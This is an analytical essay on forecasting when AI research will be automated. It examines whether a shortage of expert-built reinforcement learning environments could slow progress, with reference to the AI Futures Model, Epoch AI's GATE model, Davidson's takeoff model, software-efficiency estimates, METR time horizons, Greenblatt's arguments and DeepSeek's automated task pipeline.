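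Coding uplift is more promising because it concerns work that companies need done, including vague projects without a ready-made grader. If a lack of suitable environments kept AI from learning such work, its help to engineers should grow more slowly. But uplift can rise because engineers learn to use existing models better, which would hide a shortage of environments for a while. Uplift has also become hard to measure. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast and worked at METR when he recorded the episode, said that developers no longer want to work without AI just to provide a comparison.

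Even if uplift were measured correctly, the model's explanation for a slowdown in its growth could be wrong. In the model, slower growth would imply that the remaining coding tasks were harder and that the Automated Coder required more effective compute, a requirement that faster AI research could then meet. If the real cause were a shortage of human experts to write and check tasks, faster research would help much less.

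Revenue covers the widest range of work. It could reflect a lack of good training tasks in law, medicine or finance, which the coding measures would miss. But it also depends on prices, on how many customers adopt existing models, and on how much compute the company uses to serve them, so a company could run short of new environments while its sales kept growing. Revenue would probably be the slowest of the three anchors to reflect a shortage and the hardest to interpret.

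Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is reassuring about the overall trend but less so about environments, because all three anchors extrapolate from a period in which companies obtained enough environments to keep progress fast. Halstead worries about whether AI systems are truthful and do what people want, and his reasoning also applies to environments. He says that past problems with these qualities should already be part of the uplift trend, but that the trend could slow if the qualities are essential and cannot improve as quickly as technical skill.

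The anchors also stop mattering once coding is automated, because they only determine the effective compute needed to reach that milestone. The rest of the takeoff depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves. In August, Lifland raised his estimate of this rate by about 10 percent after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, a group that tests research taste. According to Halstead, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on the group's tasks. Those tasks have checkable answers, so the results are weaker evidence of how quickly AI would learn taste in research without a reliable grader.

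### Kokotajlo's case for more environments

The model has no term for environments, but they are central to Kokotajlo's own reasoning. In the December post, he is unsure whether AI must learn continuously on the job, or learn from far fewer examples, before it can automate AI research. He finds it plausible that much larger versions of current systems could do all or almost all of the work if companies trained them on environments that were orders of magnitude more diverse, with many tasks that were orders of magnitude longer.

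Under this approach, an AI company would use existing abilities to compensate for the missing ones. It could make up for the amount of data each skill requires by collecting experience from all of its deployed agents. To keep up with new work, it could update the model's weights regularly, give agents large collections of files to work from, and "quickly build and train on new RL environments." Kokotajlo expects AI to help discover more efficient ways of learning once research has accelerated.

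Kokotajlo held a similar view when work on AI 2027 began in 2024. Lifland recalled on AXRP that Kokotajlo thought AI was already good at most things except long projects, and that companies had done little training on those. Kokotajlo thought a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough.

Cost is a serious obstacle to this plan if people have to build the environments. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments. Buying a hundred times as much would cost over $100 billion at the same prices, and longer tasks would presumably cost more each. The plan is much more plausible if AI can write the tasks and check the graders. Companies could also reuse settings and collect long tasks from their agents' everyday work, but they would still need a reliable way to score the results.

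Kokotajlo also expects that companies won't be able to keep expanding reinforcement learning at the recent pace once it takes up most of their training compute. That would leave less compute for the much larger collection of environments he has in mind. Companies could still reach that larger collection because total training compute is growing, but it might take years.

### The November revision

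The forecast dates moved much earlier in November 2026, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

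METR's estimate is some evidence that human environment-building has not strictly limited progress so far. If progress required environments in fixed proportion and their supply had not grown, Anthropic could not have doubled its pace. But the supply may well have grown, either because the company bought more environments or because its AI helped build them. The estimate covers only total progress, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

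The public cannot see the more detailed evidence. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. His *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. The doubling also refers to scores on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. Companies can build training environments for such tasks relatively easily, so progress on these tasks could keep accelerating even while a shortage of good graders held back progress on vaguer work.

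## Does Epoch AI's GATE model contain a supply of training tasks?

Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model, released in March 2025, simulates the world economy rather than a single AI company. It has no equation for data or training environments. Building environments can count only as part of the world's spending on software research, so automation can increase the money available for it, but AI never does the work in the model.

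### The loop from investment to output

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) connects three modules. In the first, investment buys chips and research, which together supply effective compute. In the second, effective compute trains and runs AI systems that can do a growing share of the economy's tasks. In the third, human and AI workers produce the world's output, and part of it pays for more chips and research. A social planner, an imaginary single decision-maker, chooses the investments that make households best off over time.

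Effective compute, C, here covers all the world's AI chips rather than one company's training run. With S as software efficiency, it changes over time according to

Ċ = C · (Ṡ/S) − δ · C + I · H · S

The first term is the gain from better software, which applies to every chip already in use. The second is the loss of old chips, at a rate δ that defaults to 30 percent a year. The third is the contribution of new chips, where I is investment and H is the computing power a dollar buys.

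The planner divides effective compute between training AI and running it. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, then depends on total training compute, C_T:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log C_T − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the outset, 10 percent. C_start is the amount of training beyond which further training automates more tasks, and C_full is the amount at which AI can do all of them. C_full defaults to 10^36.5 operations, from a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra that draws on comparisons with the human brain. C_start defaults to about 10^30.6, and each tenfold increase beyond it automates another 15 percent of tasks. AI can also make up for limited training by computing for longer on a task, which can have the same effect as up to about 300 times as much training.

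GATE's third module combines tasks with the same type of formula that the AI Futures Model uses for coding, but with an exponent of −0.65 instead of −2, so a shortage of one task reduces total labor less. If AI did half of all tasks in unlimited quantity and people moved to the other half, total labor would rise about 5.8-fold, compared with 2.8-fold in the AI Futures Model.

Training environments would matter most in GATE's second module. In GATE, AI can do a task as soon as training compute passes that task's threshold, whether or not anyone has built an environment for training on it. Epoch AI takes no position on which tasks AI will be able to do first. Tasks with a ready-made grader would probably be automated before others that need the same compute.

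### Data in the definitions and the limitations

Software efficiency improves through research:

Ṡ/S = θ · S^(−φ) · R^λ

This is the Jones formula, with the money spent on software research, R, in place of labor and φ in place of β. The constant θ makes the formula match the starting rate of progress, 70 percent a year. Another factor, left out here, slows progress as software approaches a ceiling of 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency.

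Epoch AI's documentation describes this research as "developing better AI algorithms and using higher quality data." It also says GATE is most useful if one assumes that AI improves solely through more physical compute and better algorithms. The two statements are compatible if better data counts as an algorithmic improvement, as it does in Epoch AI's other work on software progress. Either way, GATE does not include a supply of data that could run short or a separate price for data.

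Erdil and colleagues list this omission among the model's limitations. They warn that the predicted dates for automation could be too early if data became scarce or poor while compute stayed abundant. Their examples are running out of public training data and the cost of gathering data in the physical world, but the same warning applies to a shortage of expert-written tasks. They suggest that a later version could include data as a second input that complements compute.

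The GATE paper comes close to discussing graders when it notes that running a model many times and combining its answers works especially well if software can verify the solutions. But GATE sets the same upper limit on extra computing time for every task, including those that nobody knows how to check.

Treating better data as software efficiency has another drawback, because in GATE, S multiplies the compute for running AI as well as for training it. A new set of legal training tasks might teach a model to draft contracts, but it wouldn't make AI bookkeepers cheaper to run. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a single measure of effective compute cannot distinguish lower costs for existing abilities from entirely new abilities.

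### Spending or automated researchers?

AI Futures Project groups GATE with Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model. It describes both models as dividing AI research into many tasks, with the amount of research done depending partly on the share of those tasks that AI can do, along with experiment compute and the compute that runs AI workers. GATE's equations do not fit this description, because the research equation includes dollars, R, but neither the automated share of tasks, f, nor any form of labor. In GATE, f is the share of tasks automated across the whole economy, and it affects the production of goods and services. The description is accurate about other features, such as the compute requirement for full automation and the diminishing returns to research.

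Erdil and colleagues measure research by spending to avoid tracking human and AI labor separately. They add that total spending becomes a more relevant measure as AI replaces some researchers. Spending is a sensible way to count both kinds of labor, since a company can spend its budget on either. But θ is constant, so a dollar buys no more research in GATE when AI becomes a better researcher, even if AI doubles what every researcher can accomplish at the same cost.

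Automation can still speed up research slightly by making the world richer. If world output doubles and the planner spends the same share of it on software research, progress is only 10 percent faster with the default λ of 0.14. Increasing the research budget a hundredfold, from the starting $5 billion a year to $500 billion, would not quite double the pace. Erdil and colleagues arrived at 0.14 by taking an estimate of 0.4 for research labor, from the chess program Stockfish, and multiplying it by 0.35 because extra spending buys less than a proportional amount of labor.

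*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) concludes that GATE does not allow a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it, in which AI improves itself without much economic growth. In GATE, software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000 percent.

Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, raised a similar concern. He could not tell how the model accounted for more capable AI speeding up research, and he noticed that it did not allocate compute separately to experiments. He spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed parts of it, so his confusion alone would be weak evidence, but the equations support both points.

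GATE has a budget that could cover building environments, but it doesn't model the workforce that would build them. The starting budget is also narrow. Erdil and colleagues estimate it as 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, or $5 billion, which leaves out outside vendors and the experts they hire. Anthropic has reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion a year on environments, which would be more than a fifth of GATE's figure for the entire world.

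### Davidson's earlier model

GATE takes its method of linking compute to automation from Davidson, but his model treats research differently. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it has three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Each combines capital, human labor and effective compute, and each has its own level of automation. As AI becomes able to do more research tasks, compute replaces human labor and research speeds up directly. AI Futures Project's description fits this model well.

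Like GATE, Davidson's model does not list data among its inputs. Building environments would presumably be one of the software research tasks, which AI takes over along with the others. The model can therefore represent AI doing this work, but it cannot represent environments lagging behind the rest of software research.

The separate levels of automation also allow AI to transform research before it transforms the economy. *Monte Carlo analysis*, which samples the model's settings according to Davidson's beliefs, gives these median dates:

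| Share of tasks automated | AI research and development | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | late 2036 | early 2038 |
| 100% | late 2042 | early 2043 |

GATE gives research no such head start. If companies build environments for AI research before they build them for medicine or law, Davidson's structure is more realistic than GATE's.

The dates from Davidson's model depend heavily on the inputs. The median date for AGI, defined as AI that could readily do all cognitive work, is 2043 in the table's simulation and 2045 in the written description. AI Futures Project gives 2040 for Davidson's own choice of settings, and says the median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms. None of these changes involves a different assumption about training tasks.

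### Imitating a shortage of environments

A GATE user who expects environments to run short has to represent the shortage through settings meant for something else.

| Setting and default | Change | What the change misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for full automation, 10^36.5 operations | Raise it | Enough chips can always replace missing environments |
| Highest share of tasks AI can do, 100% | Lower it | The shortage never ends |
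| Effect of research spending (λ), 0.14 | Lower it | Algorithm research suffers equally |
| Adjustment costs for compute, exponent of 4 | Raise it | Chips become scarce instead of environments |

The simplest change is to raise the compute requirement, which delays automation, especially of the hardest tasks. At the default settings, a tenfold increase in C_full raises C_start only about 2.8-fold. Environments for the hardest tasks are probably also the hardest to build. But the planner could respond by buying more chips, and a bigger training run does not provide a way to grade work that nobody knows how to score.

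Lowering the maximum share of tasks that AI can automate better suits someone who thinks some work will never have a reliable grader. Epoch AI's documentation gives 80 percent as an example. At that setting, people would do the remaining 20 percent forever, even if AI later learned to build the missing environments.

A lower λ comes close to describing a shortage of experts. Because θ keeps the starting pace at 70 percent a year, lowering λ affects only how much extra money helps. The paper gives the other research setting, φ, a default of 0.32, but the documentation sets the ratio of λ to φ at 1.25, which implies a φ of about 0.11. Once software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025, the same spending would produce progress 4.4 times as slow as at the start under the paper's value, and 1.7 times as slow under the documentation's. This discrepancy could easily hide the effect of a modest environment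 shortage. A user who lowers λ but keeps the ratio fixed also lowers φ, which makes later improvements easier to find and partly cancels the intended slowdown.

The adjustment costs have the most suitable form but apply to the wrong input. They represent the difficulty of expanding chip production quickly:

cost multiple = ((1 + a · x)^χ − 1) / (χ · a · x)

Here x is the year's new chips as a fraction of the existing stock, a is 2 years and χ is 4. Adding a tenth of the stock in a year raises the price per chip to about 1.3 times normal, adding half raises it to 3.75 times, and doubling the stock raises it to 10 times. Environment builders may also find it harder to expand quickly, because of supervision and quality control. GATE applies no such premium to software research, so the planner can multiply that budget immediately.

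All four settings also stay fixed during a simulation, so a user can make environments scarce throughout, but not scarce at first and then plentiful once AI learns to build them. Modeling that change would require a separate supply of environments, with AI labor as one of its inputs.

### Sensitivity results and the 2034 date

Epoch AI says in its documentation that, in its experience, four settings matter most: the compute needed for full automation, the range of compute over which automation happens, the returns to hardware research, and the returns to software research. It promises a sensitivity analysis to clarify their influence. The results its staff published in 2025 mostly concern growth and investment rather than dates, and none of them varies the supply of data.

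Potlogea and Ho compared the default model with a version that adds three obstacles: investors are unsure how much AI can automate, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, and workers cannot move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. In the default model, economic growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. With all three obstacles, growth is 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation but still exceeds 30 percent near full automation. This suggests that GATE still predicts rapid growth under several kinds of friction. The comparison does not show whether it would do so with a shortage of data, because none of the three obstacles prevents AI from learning a task.

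*GATE* (2025), the post that announced Epoch AI's model, gives the closest published result on timing. Even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the simulated world economy accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The post also notes that the model treats every task as automatable given enough compute and innovation, so this result assumes that training environments are not an obstacle.

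AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings give an AGI date of 2034. Epoch AI's documentation says that GATE's outputs depend on the chosen assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own predictions, and that the specific numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

In GATE's default run, the planner puts about $25 trillion into AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. Adding investor uncertainty and limited rewards for developers lowers that share only to about 15 percent. Actual investment was far lower, which suggests that the model's date of 2034 is too early. But the model's software progress starts at 70 percent a year, slower than the yearly tripling in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, which suggests that 2034 is too late. Greenblatt also found even the website's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median expectation for takeoff. A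 shortage of environments would move the date later, but GATE can't be used to estimate by how much.

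## Do measured trends already include the work of building environments?

A forecaster can leave out environment-building and still get the right date if better environments have already contributed to the trend being extrapolated and keep improving at a similar pace. Forecasters use two kinds of trend. One is the rate of software progress, which sets the starting pace in GATE and helps determine diminishing returns in the AI Futures Model. The other is capability, measured by time horizons, coding uplift or an index of test scores. The capability trend includes the effect of environments much more fully.

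### What software estimates count

Researchers estimate software efficiency from the known or estimated training compute, release dates and test scores of models. If a later model reaches the same score with a tenth of the compute, they record a tenfold gain, whether its developer invented a better algorithm or cleaned up the training text and bought better practice problems.

Epoch AI's 2026 essay on software progress, by Anson Ho, describes two ways to estimate the rate of progress. The first tracks how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. Few models have the same level of capability, so some estimates are absurd, including one of 30,000-fold a year. The second fits a statistical model to compute, capability and time together. Ho used this approach in an earlier paper, which assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill,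 an MIT researcher, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

Coverage is a bigger problem for anyone interested in environments. Companies use environments in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, and they publish little about how much compute this stage takes. A 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, threefold a year, covers only initial training. Later estimates include some post-training but still mostly reflect the first stage. Yet post-training gains can be large. Ho puts the gain from early reasoning models, which companies trained to work through problems step by step, at roughly tenfold on two science and mathematics tests. A forecaster who bases the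 rate of software progress on initial training alone would miss such gains, so the first condition fails for many published estimates. Ho's tenfold guess does cover all training, but it depends more on his judgment.

### How much of the gain is better data?

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce such high rates. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have increased about a million times in that period, yet the two models' designs are not very different. He thinks better data is an important part of the explanation, as are algorithms whose benefits grow with the size of the training run.

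For the first explanation, he relies mainly on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge compares Llama 2 with the later Qwen3, which has a nearly identical architecture and training setup but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the skills that benchmarks test. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers as far as he could tell. Millidge warns that his case is "theoretically just vibes," because he relies on experience in the field rather than detailed measurements. His comparison also mixes better data with more data, which takes more compute to train on.

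Ho adds the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute, which looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold only if the compute that trained the teacher is left out. Environments create a similar gap. The hours that engineers and doctors spend on tasks are not counted as training compute, so a model's gains from their work look like gains in efficiency. Ho is still not convinced that data explains all of the measured progress, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

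The evidence for the second explanation comes from MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The paper found that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Most of the other innovations tested had small effects that did not grow with scale and together came to less than tenfold. If the pattern holds for large models, much of what looks like software progress is a side effect of buying more chips. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. Ho also observes that AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily.

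As a direct test, Millidge had proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes such an experiment from 2026. The experimenters paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained small models with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten relatively easy tests. The newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the 2019 data did, while the newest design made it 3.7 times as efficient.

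The experimenters found that the gains from data and design were mostly independent. Separate, additive effects for the two explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores, so neither improvement seemed to need the other. Multiplying the two gains would still overstate total progress, because their product is 44-fold, while the experimenters measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They also expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb poor text along with good. And some design improvements are valuable because they make very large training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models cannot measure.

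The experiment is good evidence that better text produced much of the measured gain in initial training, at least for small models. It involved no reinforcement learning, so it only indirectly supports the idea that better environments have had a similar effect.

### Did past gains use up an existing stock?

Even if data explains most past progress, it may not keep driving progress at the same rate. Companies started with a huge stock of human writing, collected more of it, and learned to pick out the best parts. More researchers, human or AI, cannot create another stock of human writing that large. A forecaster who extends the old rate of software progress may therefore be counting on a resource that companies have largely used up.

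The Dwarkesh Podcast results are open to this objection because most of the text collections in the experiment are selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl. Dwarkesh Podcast acknowledges that further selection has a limit. Ryan Greenblatt replied that many of the historical improvements came from work that automated researchers could do by trial and error, such as training models on different selections and keeping whichever works best. That could speed up progress for a while, but it would not enlarge the stock of text.

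A better reply is that companies no longer depend only on text they find. Millidge describes a move from uncurated web pages toward synthetic data, expert-written examples and custom environments aimed at particular skills. Web text was never a close match for many of those skills, so more targeted data can improve on it. The objection is much weaker for environments than for text because people can keep building new environments, though this takes labor and, in many fields, a reliable grader.

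Millidge thought that if companies had to write practice material for every skill, AI still lacked an essential ability to learn, so he moved slightly toward longer timelines. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also lists data among the inputs that will not keep growing at the same rate forever. So the second condition depends on how fast companies can expand environment-building, which we cannot infer from the past rate of software progress.

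### Greenblatt's case that the trend already includes better environments

Capability trends avoid the coverage problem because they include gains from any stage of training. If better environments help a model finish longer coding tasks, its time horizon rises. It is unclear whether further improvement in environments would only sustain such a trend or push progress above it.

Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in its post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that better environments had already driven a substantial part of AI progress in late 2024 and 2025. He was answering people who thought that companies had so far used poor environments and that AI would jump ahead once they got good ones. He expected better environments to remain important for another year or two, but mostly as one of the many advances that keep the trend going. People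 inside a company may see each advance as a breakthrough, but progress would slow without a steady supply of them.

He allowed for exceptions, counting perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale and large-scale training on text. That suggests one break a decade, though he was open to anything from one every 7 years to one every 20. If breaks occur at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in three years is about 26 percent, or 14 to 35 percent across his range. Any particular advance in environments is unlikely to be the next break, but a three-year forecast should allow for a break from some source.

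His cost estimates explain why he expected environments to improve steadily. He guessed that OpenAI would spend about $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion, and thought a company could reasonably spend 5% of its budget on environments. A billion dollars would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000. Builders could also produce similar tasks in batches, which would justify more work on each batch.

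Greenblatt also estimated that training on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000 in compute, for 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. A company might sensibly spend a similar amount on building the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees later reported $200 to $2,000 per task, which overlaps with the upper part of this range. Anthropic has reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion a year on environments, well over the $300 million that would be a twentieth of $6 billion. Spending therefore seems to have grown at least as fast as Greenblatt thought reasonable.

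### Late investment and other objections

One objection is that companies only recently began to invest seriously in the quality of environments, so the benefits don't yet show in the trend. Greenblatt replied that the people and money for this work would come from other projects that were probably not much less useful. He argued that companies had always shifted effort toward whatever looked most promising, and that the trend already reflected those shifts. Progress would exceed the trend only if environments were a much better use of resources than the alternatives, and he saw little public evidence for that.

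His reply assumes that companies allocate their effort fairly well. A commenter on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* doubted this, because AI companies are short of people and of capacity to test ideas. Another noted that Anthropic took about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's earlier chatbots, and Google more than two years, and so expected companies to get reinforcement learning right only in 2026 or 2027. Such delays make it more plausible that the benefits had not yet arrived in 2025. But they do not imply a sudden jump, because companies would solve their problems at different times and the quality checks that environment builders describe are slow.

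A second objection is that AI may soon build good environments for itself, which would start a feedback loop. Greenblatt accepted that this could accelerate progress but saw no reason to expect a sudden threshold. AI would help people build mediocre environments before it could build good ones alone, so its contribution should grow gradually. He guessed that human engineers need a few days to create a new class of environments, so AI might need an 80 percent time horizon of at least 24 hours to do most of that work. He expected AI to reach that horizon in about three years.

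One reader thought Greenblatt should give this feedback loop more weight, since Greenblatt himself expected substantial gains from automating the work. Another suggested that Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive worlds, might produce video game environments for less than the cost of an hour of developer time. Greenblatt replied that Genie probably didn't matter, because he mostly had software engineering environments in mind. A third thought companies could already largely automate training on publicly available software tools, but that this wouldn't bring much benefit.

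Greenblatt's gradual picture is persuasive for the early stages but less so near full automation, when the share of work left to people limits the speedup. Cutting that share from a tenth to a hundredth would raise the limit from tenfold to a hundredfold, even if the cut required only a modest improvement in AI's ability to check graders. The share of the work AI can already do is therefore important evidence about when such a change might come.

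Greenblatt also considered the possibility that companies had been making serious mistakes in large training runs and would soon stop. He expected the mistakes to continue, because companies keep moving to larger scales before mastering the current one. Even if fixing the mistakes increased effective compute fourfold, the gain would equal only about half a year of progress.

The last objection concerned rumors that OpenAI had found a much better way to verify answers, which helped its AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Better verification might help developers build environments by producing graders for vaguer tasks. But Greenblatt doubted that a method for checking written proofs would carry over to software engineering, where he guessed it would add less than three months of progress. He also noted that Google DeepMind had done about as well at the Olympiad,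 probably without the same method.

### Reinforcement learning's early growth

The recent trend may also include growth that companies cannot repeat. Kokotajlo points out that reinforcement learning must expand more slowly once it takes up most of the training compute. If it starts at 1 percent of a company's training compute, expanding it a hundredfold, with everything else unchanged, only doubles the total. Reinforcement learning then accounts for about half, and the next tenfold expansion would multiply the total by 5.5.

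The philosopher Toby Ord likewise argues that companies could scale up reinforcement learning so quickly because they started from a very low base, and that further increases of that size will soon be impractical. A commenter on the 2025 post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* thought this rapid scale-up could explain the recent speedup in METR's trend. The commenter's explanation was that reinforcement learning was catching up with initial training, and that the whole effect would bring later time horizons forward by less than a year. Greenblatt had also raised the possibility of a slowdown in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), but he expected steady returns from at least another hundredfold to thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning and thought much more algorithmic progress was possible.

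If reinforcement learning grew more slowly, companies would need fewer additional tasks each year, so human environment builders could keep up more easily. But to keep capability on trend, each unit of training would have to teach more, so the tasks would need to be of higher quality.

### How the 2025 predictions fared

Greenblatt expected AI to complete half of month-long software tasks in about three years if the trend continued, provided the tasks were self-contained and easy to check. METR's revised measurements, published in January 2026, put GPT-5's 50 percent time horizon at 214 minutes in August 2025. The horizon would have to double about every 6.5 months to reach a working month of 167 hours three years later. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives two alternative trends, a doubling time of 7 months since 2019 and one of 4 months since 2024, and predicts that future models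 will follow the faster trend more closely.

The table extends each trend from GPT-5 and compares it with METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview in March.

| Doubling time from August 2025 | February 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.5 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 6.5 months (implied by Greenblatt) | 6.8 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 4 months | 10.1 hours | 12.0 hours |
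| METR's result | about 12 hours | at least 16 hours |

So far, time horizons have grown faster than Greenblatt expected and roughly in line with the 4-month trend or slightly above it. This evidence is weaker than it may look in the table, because METR's usual error is about a factor of two and its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post had warned that the METR trend was noisy and covered only about two years, and thought a slowdown by 2027 was more likely than a speedup.

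The Epoch Capabilities Index supports Greenblatt's view better. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. Between August 2025 and September 2026, it rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. Any improvement in environments over that period left the index close to its existing trend. There is also no sign yet of the slowdown that should follow if reinforcement learning had given only a temporary boost, although companies may still be getting the last of that boost.

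Greenblatt's estimate of when AI could build environments mostly by itself now looks late by his own criterion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, the rate Kokotajlo adopted in 2026, it would reach 24 hours in the spring of 2027, more than a year earlier than Greenblatt guessed. The criterion is speculative, because METR's tasks are easy to score, whereas much of the difficulty in building an environment is making sure the score is right.

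METR later found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which is harder to reconcile with an unbroken trend. But METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance, and Greenblatt had said that automating AI research could make progress accelerate. The finding would be evidence against his view of environments only if AI-built environments had caused much of the speedup, and the published estimate does not separate their effect from that of other AI assistance.

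### Why a trend cannot identify its cause

Several inputs have grown together, so very different explanations can fit the same trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from the fact that both time horizons and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In its model, spending on compute also produces algorithmic progress, which makes growth in the time horizon proportional to growth in compute. A model with environments as a second driver could fit the past equally well. Millidge thought it plausible that companies' spending on data was growing three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as their spending on compute.

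An invented example shows what is at stake. Let g_H, g_C and g_E be the number of doublings a year in the time horizon, training compute and the supply of useful environments. If each doubling of an input adds a fixed number of doublings to the horizon, then

g_H = a · g_C + b · g_E

where a and b measure the effect of compute and of environments. Suppose compute and environments both double twice a year while the horizon doubles three times. The values a = 1.5 and b = 0 fit perfectly, with environments having no effect. So do a = 0.5 and b = 1, with environments responsible for two-thirds of the growth. If the supply of environments then stopped growing, the horizon would keep doubling every 4 months in the first case but only every 12 months in the second. More years of the same data would not help a forecaster choose between them, because the two inputs would still be growing in step.

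OpenAI's recent models come closer to a useful comparison. Kourabi and Patel report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series share a base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and more reinforcement learning produced all the gains for 18 months. If they are right, better initial training was not the cause. But OpenAI changed its algorithms, its reinforcement learning compute and presumably its environments during the same period, and the models also spent longer on each problem. Ord found that most of the improvement in the first step, from a base model to a reasoning model, came from making much longer reasoning useful. In one example, the chains of thought were about 30 times as long.

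A company could separate these causes by extending Millidge's test to reinforcement learning. It would train copies of one base model with the same algorithm and compute, some on its 2024 environments and others on its 2026 environments. It would also limit all of them to the same amount of reasoning per problem. The difference in results would measure the contribution of better environments. To find how much of that contribution depended on human labor, the company would also need records of who or what built and checked each task.

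## How much of the work of building environments can AI do?

AI can already build large numbers of coding tasks with very little human labor per task if it starts from software that people have written. There is less evidence for other kinds of work, so a forecaster who wants a single automation rate first has to decide which tasks to count. A pipeline can produce more tasks of a known kind, such as another bug in another Python library. It can make tasks harder so that they still teach a stronger model. It can also create tasks in a new domain that has few environments, such as chip design.

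### From a task idea to a training run

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek described one automated pipeline in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). An AI agent receives a category of task, such as planning a trip. It first builds the setting by collecting data from the internet, storing it in a database, and writing small programs that look things up, such as the weather in a city on a given date.

The agent then proposes a simple task and writes both a solution and a grader for it. The solution has to use the lookup programs and can't read the database directly. If the grader rejects the solution, the agent revises either of them until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder and repeats the process. In DeepSeek's example, the model must plan a three-day trip without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, and the budget for meals on the second day depends on the price of the hotel.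 Finding a valid plan takes a long search, but a program can check one with a few comparisons.

DeepSeek next let its model attempt the tasks during reinforcement learning, and kept those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments, but DeepSeek does not state how many it rejected. The filter keeps many very hard tasks. A task that the model has a 1 percent chance of solving on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of being kept. Some pipelines also remove easy tasks. The one in *ProgAgent* (2026) keeps only tasks with some successes and a pass rate below 80 percent.

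To find out whether the tasks taught anything useful, DeepSeek trained a copy of its model on them alone. The copy's scores rose substantially on three outside tests of tool use, so the skills carried over to tools it had not trained with. Training only on search and coding tasks did not improve scores on those tests. DeepSeek did not compare the tasks with human-built ones. The tasks made up only about 5 percent of its roughly 85,000 agent tasks, and the rest used real tools, such as web search and code from GitHub.

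### Breaking software that people wrote

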